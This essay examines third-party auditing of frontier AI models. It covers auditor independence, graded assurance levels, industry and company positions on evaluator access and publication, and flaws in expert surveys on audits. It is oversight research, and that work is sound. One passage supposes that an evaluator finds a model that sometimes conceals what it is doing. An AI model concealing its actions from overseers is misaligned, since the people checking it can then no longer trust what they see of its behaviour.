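Frontier evaluators describe many of the same problems with companies. These evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, according to Brundage and colleagues. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems. Frontier companies do have more reason to be cautious than a seller of hiring software, and safeguards against leaks and misuse take up staff time, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains.

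The dispute over publication also arises in frontier AI, in almost the same form. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, citing trade secrets. O'Neil described the same bargain in 2021.

Pay is a harder problem in frontier AI because an evaluator who loses one client has few others to turn to. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that even an evaluator with no financial stake may soften a report in the hope of being invited back, and that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard cannot prevent this. Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom work for evaluation organisations, propose that companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator.

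Auditors under contract have much less to worry about from anti-hacking law because they test with the company's permission. A researcher who probes a public chatbot without permission may lose the account or face a legal threat. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called for legal protection for such researchers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists enforcing such protections as an unresolved question.

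Audit methods carry over less well to frontier models. In the 2021 survey, 74 per cent of all respondents rejected the idea that a bias audit can ignore a system's code and methodology, but only 38 per cent of independent auditors did. A journalist in the 2024 interviews similarly argued that outputs are what affects people and that access to a system's internals can be a trap. Focusing on outputs makes sense for a hiring tool, because an auditor who sees enough of its decisions can measure how it treats different groups. It is much less convincing for a frontier model, whose ordinary replies may never show what it could do without its safeguards.

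### How far auditors and policy specialists agree

Auditors agree that companies should undergo audits, as did the experts who backed model audits almost unanimously in 2023. Most of the auditors' complaints are not arguments against audits. Auditors who have watched companies refuse to cooperate have good reason to want a law that requires companies to do so.

The two groups' surveys let them report different problems. The instructions in the 2024 survey largely excluded unwilling companies, limited access and weak auditors, although some specialists raised standards and independence in written comments. The finding that 98 per cent of the specialists thought audits feasible does not contradict the auditors, because the specialists were rating a kind of audit that few auditors had had the chance to do.

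A law can remove some of the barriers. The Illinois audit requirement addresses companies' unwillingness to be audited and, on paper, auditors' lack of access. It bans fees that depend on the result, but auditors will still hope to be hired again. It also can't produce agreed tests or increase the number of skilled auditors.

The widest difference concerns what happens after an audit. In 2021, auditors' most common unmet need was a commitment from the company to fix the problems they found. Experts in the thresholds survey supported a pause for models that cross a capability threshold without adequate safeguards, but less strongly than they supported accredited outside checks. Experts might well back the commitment auditors wanted, since it is much milder than a pause, but none of the three policy surveys covered it.

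## What companies and policy specialists said in 2025 and 2026

The last of the large policy surveys closed in March 2025, and no known 2026 survey is devoted to frontier AI auditing, so the evidence on more recent opinion is less direct. It comes mainly from a joint proposal by 48 specialists, a report by the companies' association and a survey of foreign policy experts that touches on government oversight. A dispute in autumn 2026 over who controls evaluators' reports also showed what two leading companies would accept.

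### Four grades of audit

Respondents to the 2024 survey could call audits infeasible without saying whether they meant three weeks of tests or years of supervision. Brundage and colleagues separate the two in their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), published in January 2026. The levels grade audits by how much confidence the findings deserve, which depends largely on how much time the auditor has, how much the company reveals and how much the auditor must take on trust.

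| Level | Time | Main access | Ready when, as judged in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Now | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inside of key systems; samples of logs; safety documents; staff interviews | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
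| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records across the company's computers and unannounced inspections | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a company says that it tested whether a new model could help with cyberattacks before releasing it, and that the model stayed below the company's limit. At AAL-1, an auditor would spend a few weeks running private tests on the model and reading documents about the release. If the auditor found nothing alarming, they could report that, but they would still have to trust the company about a great deal, including whether customers get the same model.

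An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests, check that the tested model is the one in use, and ask staff how the company actually decided to release it. This could reveal that a company had reported only its best results, but probably not that it had secretly trained a stronger model.

To find a hidden model, an AAL-3 auditor would check how the company had used its computing power. If a tenth of its chips had spent three months on unexplained work, the auditor would have good reason to investigate further. At AAL-4, auditors would also consider that the company might have forged its records. They would take hardware apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade" assurance because the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement.

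They recommend that all frontier AI undergo audits at AAL-1 or above, and that the leading companies soon move up to AAL-2. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. The 2027 dates in the table depend on significant investment beginning soon.

"Now" in the first row means that a few evaluators had completed an AAL-1 audit, not that such audits were normal. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice, at a time when most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, so making it the minimum would have been a big change. They are not quite consistent about whether frontier audits existed. They write that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist, but they count a review by METR among the first AAL-1 audits. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and three of the paper's 48 authors work there.

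The forecast for AAL-2 looks optimistic even on the paper's own terms. It depended on better ways to protect trade secrets and on standard methods, which auditors had been asking for since at least 2021. An accredited organisation is also supposed to carry out an AAL-2 audit, yet the paper recommends setting up an accreditation programme.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If the estimates are roughly right, a company at the Illinois threshold of $500 million in revenue would spend at most 0.12 per cent of its revenue on an AAL-1 audit. Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to these estimates, but such a company could afford even ten times the price.

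Independent experts are scarcer than funding. Many people who know frontier AI well own shares in the companies, and Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding them all would leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit and require others on the team to disclose theirs. In other industries, it is a common warning sign if an audit firm gets more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees from one client. An auditor whose only clients were five frontier AI companies paying equal fees would get 20 per cent from each, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

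### Why 48 authors are weaker evidence than 48 answers

According to a note on the proposal's first page, each of the 48 authors contributed to one or more sections, and only Brundage, the corresponding author, necessarily endorses all the claims. Someone who reviewed the pages on insurance may have no view on whether AAL-3 is possible by 2027, so the proposal is not equivalent to a survey in which all 48 agreed.

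Even without that note, joint authorship would be weaker evidence than a survey, because a shared text can hide disagreements that separate, private answers would show. A co-author who thinks AAL-3 is ten years away might accept the text once the word "uncertain" is added. The published date of "possibly early 2027" could therefore be the typical guess among the co-authors, the most optimistic one, or Brundage's own.

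A joint paper also has no response rate, unlike the 2023 survey, so nobody outside the project knows how many people declined to join this one. Specialists who think frontier auditing is a bad idea had little reason to put their names to it.

Many of the authors have a professional interest in audits. Brundage leads AVERI, a nonprofit that he says in *The Launch of AVERI* is working out how to make third-party auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". AVERI also endorsed the bill that became the Illinois audit law, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Other authors work for organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and none lists a frontier AI company as an employer. Some were also involved in earlier surveys. Noemi Dreksler helped run the 2023 survey, and Yoshua Bengio took part in the one on thresholds.

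The proposal has a clear advantage over the surveys because people spent time on it, while a respondent in 2023 had about 13 seconds for each statement. Authors who had tested unreleased models could point out requirements that no company would meet, or tests that don't work. I trust the paper more on what each kind of audit requires than on how many experts think it can be done.

### What the companies' association accepts

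Company staff who answered the 2023 survey gave their own opinions, and they backed model audits almost as strongly as anyone. *Third-Party Assessments* (4 August 2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI companies, is closer to an official position and much more guarded. It describes how the Forum's members use outside assessors or have considered using them. It recommends outside assessments "where appropriate" and says they can "complement" a company's internal safety work but do not replace it.

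It sorts them into three functions:

- Confirmation means checking the company's own work. If a company has tested whether its model helps with biological weapons, outside biologists might repeat the tests, review their design or ask whether the results justify the company's conclusion.
- Robustness work means testing the model by different methods. The biologists would write their own tests, or try to get round the model's refusals as an attacker would.
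- Supplementation means adding expertise or staff that the company lacks. The biologists would help the company's team design its tests in the first place.

Supplementation is useful, but it is not an audit, because nobody checks a claim or applies a standard. A company could truthfully announce that outside experts had contributed to its safety testing even if all of them had worked as extra staff. The Forum's report distinguishes the two, but readers of a company's announcement may not know to ask which one took place.

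The report explicitly excludes broader AI auditing and checks on regulatory compliance, so it doesn't show whether the companies would accept the kind of governance audit that Illinois will require. The omission isn't evidence that they would oppose one, especially since the report predates the Illinois law by almost a year.

On access, the Forum starts from nearly the opposite position to the one Brundage and colleagues took five months later. The Forum wants assessors to get only the minimum information necessary, with protection for training data and model weights, while Brundage and colleagues want access "deep enough to assure auditors". Both aims could be met in practice if auditors examined the weights on a locked-down computer at the company's offices, and Brundage and colleagues suggest arrangements of this kind. But if the company decides what information is necessary, an auditor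 who suspects a hidden problem may have to prove that it exists before getting the access needed to look for it.

The Forum also gives practical reasons why outside checks are difficult. To repeat a company's test, an assessor needs a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the original procedure, including the prompt wording and scoring rules, which the Forum concedes is often hard to achieve. Exact repetition may be impossible if the method depends on trade secrets or on equipment that the company can't safely share, and a model may give different answers to the same question anyway. Reviewing documents avoids these problems, but documents describe how safeguards should work, not how they behave under stress.

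Some of these constraints come from the companies' own choices. A company that expects an auditor to repeat its tests can save the exact model version and keep proper records from the start.

The two documents differ most plainly on independence. The Forum accepts that a company's own employees can carry out open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that did the original testing. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit teams too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance on their own. Both groups agree that capable outsiders are scarce. The Forum writes that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and it lists sustainable funding among the remaining problems.

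The report is limited as evidence of what companies think because it covers practices that members have "used or considered" without naming or counting those members. It could include a method that one company uses for every release alongside one that another company discussed once and dropped. The report does acknowledge that members often differ in their aims and approaches.

Those differences have since become public. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a disagreement over a Massachusetts Senate proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. An AAL-2 audit takes months at least, so a company on that schedule could be audited almost continuously. OpenAI backed the proposed federal requirement for yearly audits, so disagreement about the bill doesn't necessarily mean disagreement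 about audits in principle.

A company that supports outside review may also be selective about who does the reviewing. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model at the time to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

### What foreign policy experts expect of governments

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly because governments would then not have to master every technical detail. Governments would still have plenty to do under the proposal, which includes an official "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States. This overseer could withdraw accreditation, and its standards would need government approval.

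Foreign policy experts are pessimistic about this kind of supervision. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, reported that only 5 per cent of respondents expected domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, to keep pace with AI. More than 80 per cent expected AI governance to be fragmented. Their main concerns included regulatory capture, in which companies gain power over the officials meant to oversee them.

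The Council on Foreign Relations' questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked how AI and its governance would reshape international order by 2035. Most respondents predicted that institutions would fall behind. The article presents this under the heading "Experts Agree That Governance Is Failing", which overstates the finding because a forecast that institutions will fall behind is different from a judgment that today's have failed. Keeping pace is also a demanding standard, and a regulator two years behind the technology can still fine a company that refuses to let an auditor in.

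The survey is useful here mainly as a check on the 2024 results, because the specialists surveyed in 2024 had to assume competent oversight when they rated audits. If the foreign policy experts are right, that condition may be one of the harder ones to meet. But they are a different group, and many may know little about how audits work. The published takeaways also did not include a finding on whether private auditors would make the government's job easier.

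More government involvement would not necessarily make reviews more open. Semafor reported in September that organisations from the left and the right had asked the Trump administration to release an AI security framework that it was keeping secret.

### The dispute over what gets published

The 2023 survey's statement on publishing the results of outside scrutiny did not specify who would decide what to keep secret. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating with evaluators over nearly the same question.

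The talks concerned embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company alongside its staff. Anthropic and OpenAI had both said in September 2026 that they would welcome them. A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton responded by listing conditions for the companies to meet, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

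Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies were privately asking for more control than this suggests. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would learn trade secrets and take them to a rival. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

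The fear is reasonable because an embedded evaluator might see an unreleased model, its training method and the results of failed experiments, any of which could save a competitor months of work. But a ban on simultaneous work would make evaluators harder to find in a field with so few qualified people, and it would make an evaluator more dependent on a single client. Company observers could also discourage staff from speaking frankly in interviews.

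Another source told Reuters that information a company regards as secret may be just what outsiders need to judge the risk. This is part of the case for letting evaluators decide what to publish. For example, an evaluator might find that a model sometimes conceals what it is doing, and trace the behaviour to a new training method. The company would want to keep the method secret. If the evaluator left it out, readers would learn about the fault but couldn't judge whether the next model, trained the same way, is likely to have it too.

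Readers will doubt even an honest favourable evaluation if the company chooses the evaluator and can change the report. Some experts told Reuters that companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems without agreed standards and legislation to prevent it.

Anthropic and OpenAI asked for different things, according to their replies summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods, findings and what to publish. With new firms, it said it keeps a right to review and approve reports while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it does not want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removes confidential details and evaluators may disclose that it has made large cuts.

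Anthropic's approach gives established evaluators more freedom but leaves new ones with less protection. New evaluators probably make more mistakes, and a company should be able to correct those mistakes. A right to approve reports goes much further, because it lets the company hold back a report that is accurate but embarrassing. It could also affect who becomes an established evaluator, if firms that write unwelcome reports don't get a second contract.

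OpenAI's rule lets readers know that something important may be missing, which is better than an undisclosed cut, but they would still have to guess what was removed. A small cut can also matter more than a large one, because removing a single number could hide that a model had passed a danger threshold.

Brundage and colleagues had proposed a compromise in January. The company could correct factual errors in the report but not influence its conclusions. The public would get a summary or redacted version, while the board, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full text. This would protect secrets and still give the findings to people who could act on them, but outside researchers couldn't check the reasoning.

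It is hard to tell how far apart the two sides remained, because the account of the talks comes from anonymous sources and the positions were changing. Both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, according to Stan. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already allowed more editorial independence for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than in earlier outside evaluations.

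An evaluator's independence is harder to guarantee when the company being evaluated pays for the work. Anthropic chose Faculty, owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for its work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic acknowledged at the time that pooled or government funding would be better. Brundage and colleagues had called for progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to payment by the audited company, and they would not allow such payment at all at AAL-3.

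Starting in 2028, the Illinois law will require large developers to publish summaries of their audits, according to MINT Research. This will settle only part of the dispute, because a summary can leave out the details that evaluators and companies are most likely to argue about.

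## How the design of a survey changes the answers

In 2023, 98 per cent of the experts surveyed agreed that AI companies should commission third-party model audits. A year later, between 62 and 87 per cent of another group agreed that such audits would reduce a named risk, and almost two-thirds of that group included audits in a set of ten measures. These figures come from different questions, but a news story could present any of them as "expert support for audits".

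| Question about third-party model audits | Who answered | Definitions and instructions | Answers on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should companies commission them before deploying powerful models? | 51 people in 2023 | No definition of an audit | Five-point scale, "I don't know" | 98% agreed |
| Would they effectively reduce this risk? | 76 people in 2024 | Short description of the audit; assume a legal duty, good execution and a competent regulator | Five-point scale, "I don't know", "not feasible" | 62% to 87% agreed, depending on the risk |
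| Which ten measures together would reduce risk most? | The same 76 people | The same assumptions | Ten choices from 27 | 64% included audits |

The 2024 sample also had far fewer company staff, so the drop from 98 to 87 per cent could be due to the change in respondents, the change in wording or both.

The same 76 people gave all the answers in the 2024 survey, so the composition of the sample can't explain the differences between those answers. At least 17 of them (22 per cent) agreed that audits would reduce CBRN risks, such as biological weapons, but did not include audits among their ten choices. That share is twice the gap between the two surveys.

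Some of this variation reflects real opinion, since an expert can give different answers to different questions without contradicting themselves. The design of a survey distorts the results when it changes experts' answers but not the opinions the survey is meant to measure.

### What the statements left out

The 2023 questionnaire left respondents to decide what an audit was. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* briefly described an audit in which a government or independent body would help judge a model's safety. The auditor would have access to a fine-tuning API, which lets outsiders retrain a model without holding its weights, or to other suitable technical means.

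The detail gave respondents more to object to. For example, several wrote that governments might lack the expertise to audit well. But detail can also increase support. Someone who suspects that "audit" means a quick look at the paperwork may be reassured to learn that the auditor can retrain the model.

Being specific can lower agreement with a statement, as two statements from a 2023 survey show. Of the 51 respondents, 40 agreed that companies should comply with information security standards, with two named as examples. Forty-five agreed that companies' security should eventually match or exceed that of intelligence agencies, which is far more demanding but names no standard.

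Seven people chose "I don't know" for the named standards, and only one did for the comparison with intelligence agencies. Among those who gave an opinion, about 90 per cent agreed with each. People who did not recognise the names seem to have answered "I don't know" instead of agreeing, but the names do not seem to have turned anyone against the idea. Schuett and colleagues also suspected that the examples were too specific.

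Neither survey stated what an audit would cost or how long it would delay a release. Uuk and colleagues warn that respondents who agreed that a measure would reduce a risk did not necessarily want companies to adopt it. An expert might believe that a three-month audit would slightly reduce CBRN risks, but not enough to justify the delay. The survey results don't show how many of the 66 respondents who agreed that audits would reduce these risks held that view.

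The instruction to assume good execution probably raised the 2024 ratings. Suppose a respondent thinks a well-run audit would cut a risk by 30 per cent, a badly run one would achieve nothing, and four in ten audits would be well run. That respondent could agree with the statement even though they expect the average audit to cut the risk by only 12 per cent. The 2023 survey had no such instruction, so this difference alone should have made the 2024 ratings higher. Other differences in the questions or the samples must have outweighed it.

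### The habit of agreeing

Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, cite more than a hundred studies in which some respondents tended to agree with almost any statement. They list three explanations for such acquiescence:

- Some people are agreeable by temperament and want to avoid friction.
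- Some defer to a researcher who seems to have higher status and to believe the statement.
- Some take a short cut, because it is easier to think of reasons why a statement is true than reasons why it is false.

Professors and senior company staff seem unlikely to answer out of deference. It is more plausible that they took a short cut, since they rated 50 statements in a median of 11 minutes. Politeness may also have affected their answers, because the field is small and many of them know the researchers.

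The usual way to detect acquiescence is to give two random halves of a sample opposite statements. Saris and colleagues describe a European experiment in which half the respondents read that doctors usually discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it, and the other half read that doctors rarely do. Without acquiescence, the share who agree with "usually" should equal the share who disagree with "rarely". If the first share is larger, some respondents are probably agreeing out of habit.

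A third version asked how often doctors discuss treatments, with options from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always", rather than asking for agreement. Across a series of such experiments in the European Social Survey, Saris and colleagues found that agree/disagree questions produced much lower-quality answers than questions with answer options tailored to the question. Quality here means roughly how closely the answers reflect the opinion the question is meant to measure.

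Researchers dispute how much tailored answers help. *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015), which compares the two formats, says the evidence that tailored answers improve data quality is thin. Lower data quality does not necessarily mean that agreement is too high, because errors can run in both directions.

Another weakness of the AI surveys was that agreement always favoured more safety work. All 50 statements in 2023 recommended a safety or governance practice, and all 27 measures in 2024 were meant to reduce risk. *The Pragmatic American*, a study of public opinion on crime, warns in a footnote that acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, affects many types of question when all the statements point the same way.

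Even so, acquiescence can't explain the 98 per cent. In the 2024 survey on risk thresholds, the statement that AI companies alone should set the thresholds averaged -1.43 on the scale from -2 to 2. With an average that low, at most 19 per cent of those respondents can have agreed with the statement, so no more than that can have been agreeing with everything.

If the 2023 sample had the same proportion of such people, it would have included about ten. Without them, 40 of the remaining 41 respondents would have backed model audits, which is still 98 per cent. A weaker tendency to agree might have led some neutral respondents to choose "somewhat agree", but only seven people gave that answer on model audits. Counting all seven as neutral would still leave 84 per cent in favour.

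Respondents' tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given could matter more for results that are less one-sided. Removing 14 habitual agreers from the 2024 sample would lower agreement on CBRN risks from 87 to 84 per cent, but on democratic processes from 62 to 53 per cent.

A future survey could directly measure respondents' habit of agreeing with statements. It could ask half of them whether they agree that companies should commission audits before release, and the other half whether they agree that companies should be free to release models without an audit. If 94 per cent agreed with the first statement and 82 per cent disagreed with the second, the average of 88 per cent would be a better estimate of support than either figure. This assumes that the habit is equally strong in both halves and that the statements are opposites. The statements are not quite opposites, because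 someone could want companies to commission audits voluntarily and oppose any rule that forces them to.

### What "disagree" and "strongly agree" can mean

Agree/disagree questions are also ambiguous. Someone who disagrees that their health is "good" may think it is excellent or terrible. In a 2023 survey, only one person disagreed, and only somewhat, that companies should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models. That person may think audits are useless, or may want stricter audits than anyone who agreed, such as audits commissioned by a government or done before training, when there is still time to stop.

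Some people choose "strongly agree" to express how certain they are, and others to express how much they support a proposal. In 2023, governance audits drew fewer "strongly agree" answers than model audits, perhaps partly because experts were less sure what they thought of governance audits.

Before the main 2024 survey, Uuk and colleagues tried a more direct format on 15 people who were due to attend an AI safety workshop in California. They rated how effective 37 measures would be over the next five years. Third-party model audits were among the five highest-rated, but a majority did not call any measure "extremely effective", even though, under the instructions, such a measure need not remove all risk. One participant wrote that audits are powerful only if someone has defined acceptable risk and models that fail can't be deployed.

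The main survey asked whether each measure would "effectively reduce" each risk. People who consider audits moderately effective and people who consider them indispensable could both agree with that, whereas a scale of effectiveness would have separated them. The pilot was too small, and its list too different, to show how much the format changed the ratings.

### Choosing ten measures and admitting ignorance

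Forcing respondents to choose removes much of the incentive to agree, since each measure they pick uses up one of their choices. The percentages also depend on how many choices respondents get. On average, 37 per cent of respondents picked each measure when they had ten choices. That figure would have been 19 per cent with five choices and 74 per cent with twenty.

The question also asked for the best combination of ten measures, which may differ from the ten best individual measures. Suppose an expert thinks that audits and an outside review of the company's testing would each cut a risk by 20 per cent, but mostly by catching the same faults. The expert might choose only one of them and replace the other with whistleblower protection, even if that would cut the risk by only 10 per cent.

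Some measures, such as a ban on high-stakes uses of AI, ranked higher when experts chose a combination of ten measures than when they rated each one individually. Uuk and colleagues suggest that experts saw the ban as more effective alongside other measures, but also warn that such shifts may just reflect inconsistent answers to a long and complicated survey.

To measure the effect of forced choice properly, researchers would have to randomly assign respondents either to rate measures or to choose between them. In the 2024 survey, every respondent did both, so differences between people don't affect the comparison, but rating 27 measures first may have influenced their choices.

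An "I don't know" option can lower the measured level of agreement if the people who choose it are counted in the total. Leaving them out of the 2023 results raises agreement with enterprise risk management from 57 to 76 per cent, and with scrutiny by other labs from 59 to 72 per cent. Agreement with model audits stays at 98 per cent because nobody chose "I don't know" for that item.

I would keep the option anyway. Without it, people who have never heard of a practice still have to answer, and nobody can tell their guesses from considered opinions. Researchers should publish both percentages, and the full table of answers from 2023 lets readers calculate them.

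### When two wordings gave dates decades apart

The clearest experiment on wording in a survey of AI experts concerned forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Some respondents were randomly assigned to estimate when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others to estimate when this would be true of every occupation.

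The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. These dates ought to be close, since occupations consist largely of tasks. The forecasts are now out of date, but the 69-year gap still shows survey designers that similar questions can produce very different answers.

Other surveys in the same series also produced later forecasts for occupations than for tasks. The 2022 survey gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the first survey, which 352 researchers answered in 2016, the average forecast was about 45 years away for all tasks and 122 years away for all occupations.

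Grace and colleagues do not know how much of the gap comes from the words "task" and "occupation". Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and had named one that they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have made full automation seem further off.

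Another comparison in the survey has fewer such complications. One random group estimated how many years it would take for the chance of machines outperforming people at every task to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other estimated the chance of this happening within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both groups were given the same definition of the event, but the first group's answers put the 50 per cent point 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues could not tell which format was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

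A question about audits would probably be less sensitive to wording than this. A five-point scale limits how far apart answers can be, so it can't produce a 69-year gap, and it's easier to decide whether companies should hire an auditor than to date the automation of every job. But estimates of when audits will become feasible have the same weakness as other forecasts. The same experts might well give different timetables if asked "When will outside auditors have full access to every frontier model?" rather than "How likely is this by 2028?"

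### What the people who did not answer could change

All the percentages so far describe people who replied. The simplest way to account for nonrespondents is to calculate support among everyone invited, first assuming that none of the nonrespondents agree and then that all of them do.

| | 2023: companies should commission model audits | 2024: audits would reduce CBRN risks |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 92 | 303 |
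| Answered | 51 | 76 |
| Agreed | 50 | 66 |
| Support if no non-respondent agreed | 50 of 92 (54%) | 66 of 303 (22%) |
| Support if half of them agreed | 77% | 59% |
| Support if all of them agreed | 91 of 92 (99%) | 293 of 303 (97%) |

The gap between the extremes equals the share of people who did not answer, which was 45 per cent in 2023 and 75 per cent in 2024. In 2023, a majority of the people invited would still have supported audits even if all 41 non-respondents had opposed them. In 2024, a majority of the people invited would agree only if at least 86 of the 227 non-respondents (38 per cent) did.

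The low extremes are very unlikely. The 2023 figure would be 54 per cent only if every non-respondent rejected an idea that all but one of the respondents accepted. Most people ignore surveys for reasons that have little to do with audits. The 2024 survey, for example, ran over the August holidays, took a long time to complete and went to some very senior people. Because sceptics have some reason to skip a survey of proposals they dislike, the high extremes are also unlikely, though less so for 2023.

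The response rates were not unusual. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the forecasting surveys by the researcher who leads them, cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26 per cent. The 2024 survey was close to that median, and the 2023 survey was well above it. The forecasting survey of autumn 2023 reached only 15 per cent.

To limit bias, its organisers paid respondents and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people who dismissed talk of AI risk had less reason to ignore the invitation. They also looked up details of people who had not replied and found, for example, that women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate. The 2024 invitations explained the survey's purpose clearly, which was more open but made it easier for people's opinions to influence whether they took part.

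Twenty-nine people started the 2024 survey without finishing it, and Uuk and colleagues discarded their answers. The 76 who finished were about 72 per cent of those who started, compared with 95 per cent in the forecasting survey. If some of the 29 rated audits before they stopped, comparing their ratings with those of the 76 would be a simple first check for bias.

Following up with non-respondents would narrow the estimate of support, which now ranges from 22 to 97 per cent. Researchers could pick 40 of the 227 non-respondents at random, pay them, and ask only whether audits would reduce CBRN risks. If all 40 replied and 28 agreed, estimated support among the 303 would be 74 per cent, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. A margin of error would be valid because the 40 would be drawn at random from a known list.

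In the follow-up, researchers should also ask why people had not replied. Not replying because of a holiday has very different implications for the original result from not replying because the list seemed biased. Even a perfect follow-up would cover only the people on the list, not experts whom the researchers never thought to invite.

### Surveys that share people and ideas

A second survey that finds strong support for audits should make us more confident in the first, but it adds less confidence if the two share researchers, proposals and respondents.

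Noemi Dreksler worked on both the 2023 and the 2024 survey. Jonas Schuett led the 2023 survey and later the survey on thresholds, and he gave feedback on the paper about the 2024 survey. The 2024 list has 27 measures and cites the 2023 survey as a source for 15 of them, including third-party audits. A respondent in 2023 had named whistleblower protection as missing, and it became a measure in 2024 and did well.

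At least three people answered both the 2023 and 2024 surveys: Anthony Barrett, Hannah Rose Kirk and Iason Gabriel. There may have been many more, because 18 respondents in 2023 and 19 in 2024 did not agree to be named. Lennart Heim answered the 2024 survey and the survey on thresholds. Lorenzo Pacchiardi answered the 2024 survey and later co-wrote The Unjournal's summary of its reviews of the 2023 survey.

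Some respondents were also judging ideas they had helped to develop. Ben Bucknall, who answered in 2024, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, as Dreksler did, and had co-written one of the two sources for the measure on advanced model access. The survey did not show respondents these sources, but people can usually recognise their own proposals.

Frontier AI auditing is a small field, so the people who know about it read each other's papers and get invited to each other's surveys. This isn't improper, but they may share blind spots. Neither survey included a yearly outside check on whether a company follows its own safety framework, although the audit in the FRONTIER Act would be such a check.

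The 2021 survey of AI auditors is better corroboration in one respect, because it found similarly strong support in a largely different field. Its sample had its own bias, but support from two communities with different habits and worries is harder to attribute to one close-knit group.

### The case for hand-picked experts

Random sampling could reach beyond a small circle of experts, but it's not clear whom researchers should sample. The forecasting survey invited everyone its organisers could contact who had published at any of six leading AI venues in the previous year. That population was clearly defined, but only about 10 per cent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. A survey about audits with a similar sample would mostly collect first impressions from people who had never thought about the subject.

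Hand-picked samples suit questions that require specialist knowledge. Ten people who have tried to test an unreleased model are more useful for finding out what could go wrong with an audit than a thousand who haven't, and even one informed objection can be decisive. Schuett and colleagues also argue that their 92 invitees included a large share of the leading experts in a small field, so a sample of 51 is more substantial than it looks.

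The argument is weaker when researchers report percentages. A figure of 98 per cent seems to measure how common an opinion is, so its value depends on who was invited. Researchers could rely less on their own contacts by publishing their selection rules in advance. For instance, they could invite every author of a public frontier evaluation report and a set number of company lawyers, safety engineers and critics of AI regulation.

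Random sampling would not solve the wording problem either. The 69-year gap appeared in a survey of thousands of researchers whom the organisers had not picked by reputation.

### A more specific question about audits

A better survey item would describe one audit in enough detail for respondents to picture the same thing. Here is a specimen:

> Suppose that from 1 January 2028, any AI company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must have an outside audit of each new frontier model before customers or staff use it for ordinary work. A public body picks the auditor from a list of accredited firms. Six auditors spend three months at the company's offices, where they can retrain a copy of the model and read the company's own test results. The company pays $1 million and must wait for the auditors' report.
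>
> 1. Compared with the company's own tests alone, how much would this audit reduce the chance that the model helps someone make a biological weapon? (Not at all, slightly, moderately, greatly, it would increase the chance, I don't know)
> 2. How likely is it that enough qualified auditors will be available by that date? (0 to 100 per cent, I don't know)
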